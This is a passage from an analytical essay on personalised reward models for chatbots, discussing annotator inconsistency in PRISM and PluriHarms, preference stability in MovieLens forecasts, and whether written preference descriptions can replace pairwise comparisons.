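The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The median annotator can be less consistent than the total suggests if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. But if four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 59 points on average for the overall average to be 23.7. The average difference was only 35 points among the inconsistent pairs with an identical prompt and response.

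All the pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the prompts differ in meaning, so different scores can be correct. The other three express the same meaning in different words, so they give the clearest evidence of how stable a person's scores are. In 29% of 281 cases, the same person's scores for such a pair differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% by more than 30. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls a score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

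Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their conflicting scores, the cases show that people can contradict themselves but not how often they do.

All these data are scores. If someone scores every response 30 points lower on a bad day, each score looks inconsistent, but the order of the responses is unchanged. PRISM participants also saw several responses at once, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other responses shown with it. Pairwise comparisons are unaffected by a uniform shift in scores, and they specify the alternative, so inconsistency in scores isn't a direct measure of how often people would reverse their choices.

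### When inconsistency is noise

The Bradley–Terry model treats a person's inconsistency as noise around a fixed difference in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation when a person weighs different considerations on different occasions. In PRISM, one participant rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classified 14 of the 44 repeated cases this way.

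They classified another 25 as cases in which the person had no preference. These cases do less damage to a model of one person when there are many answers, because someone who tosses a coin between two greetings will choose each about half the time, and the estimated gap in reward between them will approach zero, as it should. With only a few answers, the guesses can look like a preference, since three tosses all match a quarter of the time.

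Inconsistency is more harmful when it follows a pattern. Suppose a person's choices depend on whether a dangerous request uses technical language. A flexible reward model can learn this pattern and predict the choices accurately, even though the person might reject the distinction after seeing a technical and a plain version of the same request side by side. More answers of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding parameters to the noise model is not enough, because the analyst must first decide which changes in a person's answers reflect something that person cares about.

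The main evidence offered for a pattern in the inconsistency comes from differences between annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the less consistent half's. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a difference of 15 points. A shift in the majority matters for a model shared by all annotators. A personal model avoids that problem because it fits each annotator separately, but it still depends on each person's answers reflecting stable preferences.

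Their concern that annotators may interpret an instruction such as "choose the more helpful response" differently also matters less for a personal model. One person may value information and another emotional support, which distorts an average over annotators. But if one person always interprets the instruction in the same way, a model fitted to that person will learn what they mean by it.

Inattention explains some of the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so researchers cannot use a questionnaire to screen for inconsistency in advance and have to repeat some questions instead. No one has yet tested whether removing or discounting inconsistent answers leads to better reward models.

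### Days, months and years later

A person's preferences can be consistent within an afternoon and still change later. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same questions about several political issues correlated only weakly from one time to another. Political opinions may be less stable than tastes in writing, though, and a question about an abstract policy gives people less to judge than two complete responses do.

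In 2023 and 2024, the film-recommendation site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 551 of these guesses, by 277 members, with ratings that the same members entered at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own recommendations and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained.

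Chen and colleagues describe a rating as

y = q + μ + τ + ε,

where q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously the member scores, τ is how well the film suits that member, and ε is the effect of the occasion, such as the member's mood or company. If the same member compares two films, μ cancels out, as any constant does. The occasion doesn't cancel, and no forecast made before watching the film can anticipate it.

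This limits even people's predictions of their own preferences. Members' guesses about how they would rate films put two films in the right order 72% of the time, counting only pairs they later rated differently. The trained recommenders were right 64% to 67% of the time, which was not significantly worse. When members entered their ratings months after guessing, the recommenders ordered the films at least as well as the members' guesses did, although the guesses still correlated more strongly with the ratings. The guesses may therefore partly reflect how someone feels when making them.

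Some members had rated a film years earlier and then reported that they had never seen it. Their new guesses correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings. If they had forgotten the film, they could not have repeated their first answer from memory. Such repetition is the main weakness of asking the same question twice in one sitting. But the correlation reflects a film's general appeal as well as stable personal taste, because a widely liked film tends to get high guesses and high ratings from everyone. On these old and heavily rated films, the recommenders did at least as well as the members.

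Chen and colleagues tried to replace a member's guess about a film with summaries of that member's earlier guesses about other films, including summaries that gave more weight to similar films. The summaries did not detectably improve the recommenders' forecasts, while the guess about the film itself reduced the average squared error by 26%. This is discouraging for reward models, which also have to predict from answers about other items, though they can use those answers more flexibly than the summaries did. Always asking about the item itself is impractical, since members ignored 98.8% of the site's 3 million requests for a guess.

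Fradkin and colleagues point out that separating lasting tastes in chatbot responses from temporary ones would require repeated choices by the same users over a longer period.

### A description in place of comparisons

A person can state their preferences directly instead of making dozens of comparisons. Fradkin and colleagues tested this with simulated users by turning each user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as a preference for concise answers or for tables, and adding them to the prompt. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had a predicted win rate of 68% over its responses without them. On the same prompts, choosing among ten models' responses with full knowledge of the user's tastes achieved 65%. Combining the two methods, with six models, achieved 77%.

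The responses suited the users they were written for rather than people in general, since they won only 49% of the time under the average user's tastes. But 42% of the gain over a fresh response without instructions came from adding links, which raise the fitted model's score whether or not they work. If links had no effect on the score, instructions would win 61% of the time and choosing among models would win 64%. The instructions were also based on the simulated users' exact weights. When the system first had to learn the weights from 40 comparisons, instructions achieved 63% of the gain. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can act on an accurate description of a user's preferences, but it doesn't show that people can provide one.

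In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 people to describe which paid online tasks they like and dislike, as if instructing a friend who would choose for them. The participants then ranked 50 tasks. A language model estimated how much each person would value every task from that person's description alone.

The rankings were an unreliable standard, because most participants sorted only their favourites and left the other tasks in their random starting order. The language model's estimates correlated strongly with the rankings, especially for participants who had put more effort into ranking. Two days later, 704 participants returned and chose from up to three tasks, without knowing how the researchers had selected each one.

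The selection methods simulated a market in which only one person could get each task. When many people wanted the same tasks, participants tended to prefer tasks selected using their descriptions or rankings over those from a simple game in which everyone applied for one task. The methods also resolved competition between people differently, so these preferences don't separately measure how accurate the descriptions were. Still, the same people described their tastes and judged the results, which is rare in tests of personal reward models.

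In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared three sources for predicting people's preferences: their past interactions with items, free-text profiles, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the profiles. When there were few interactions, text predicted much better than collaborative filtering, and it remained competitive as the histories grew. The table kept most of the information in the text, and combining all three sources gave the best predictions.

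These results may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses. Collaborative filtering relies mainly on data about who has interacted with an item, so it has little information when histories are short. A reward model processes the text of each response and can generalise from a few comparisons to new text, which makes it a stronger competitor. People can also easily describe what they want in a product or film, such as its price or genre. But two responses to the same prompt may differ in ways that a person notices when choosing but would not think to mention.

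A fair test for chatbots would ask each person for a written description of their preferences and a set of comparisons, then measure how well the description and the comparisons each predict that person's later choices. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) took a similar approach with films. It asked people to write at least 150 characters about the films they like and at least 150 about those they dislike, then to name five examples of each.

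A short description of a person can work better than a long one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used 152 profiles from a national survey of people's values and found that selecting the values relevant to each question worked better than putting the whole profile in the prompt. That selection is difficult to automate. Zhang and colleagues found that language models classified 20% to 40% more facts about a user as relevant than people did. The models also inferred too much from conversations, for example that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. A description in the person's own words avoids these faulty inferences, but a model can still treat too much of it as relevant.

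Descriptions also rarely specify trade-offs. Two students might both write that they want short replies with plenty of examples, although one would accept 200 extra words for another example and the other only 50. Only the first would prefer a reply with one more example and 100 more words.
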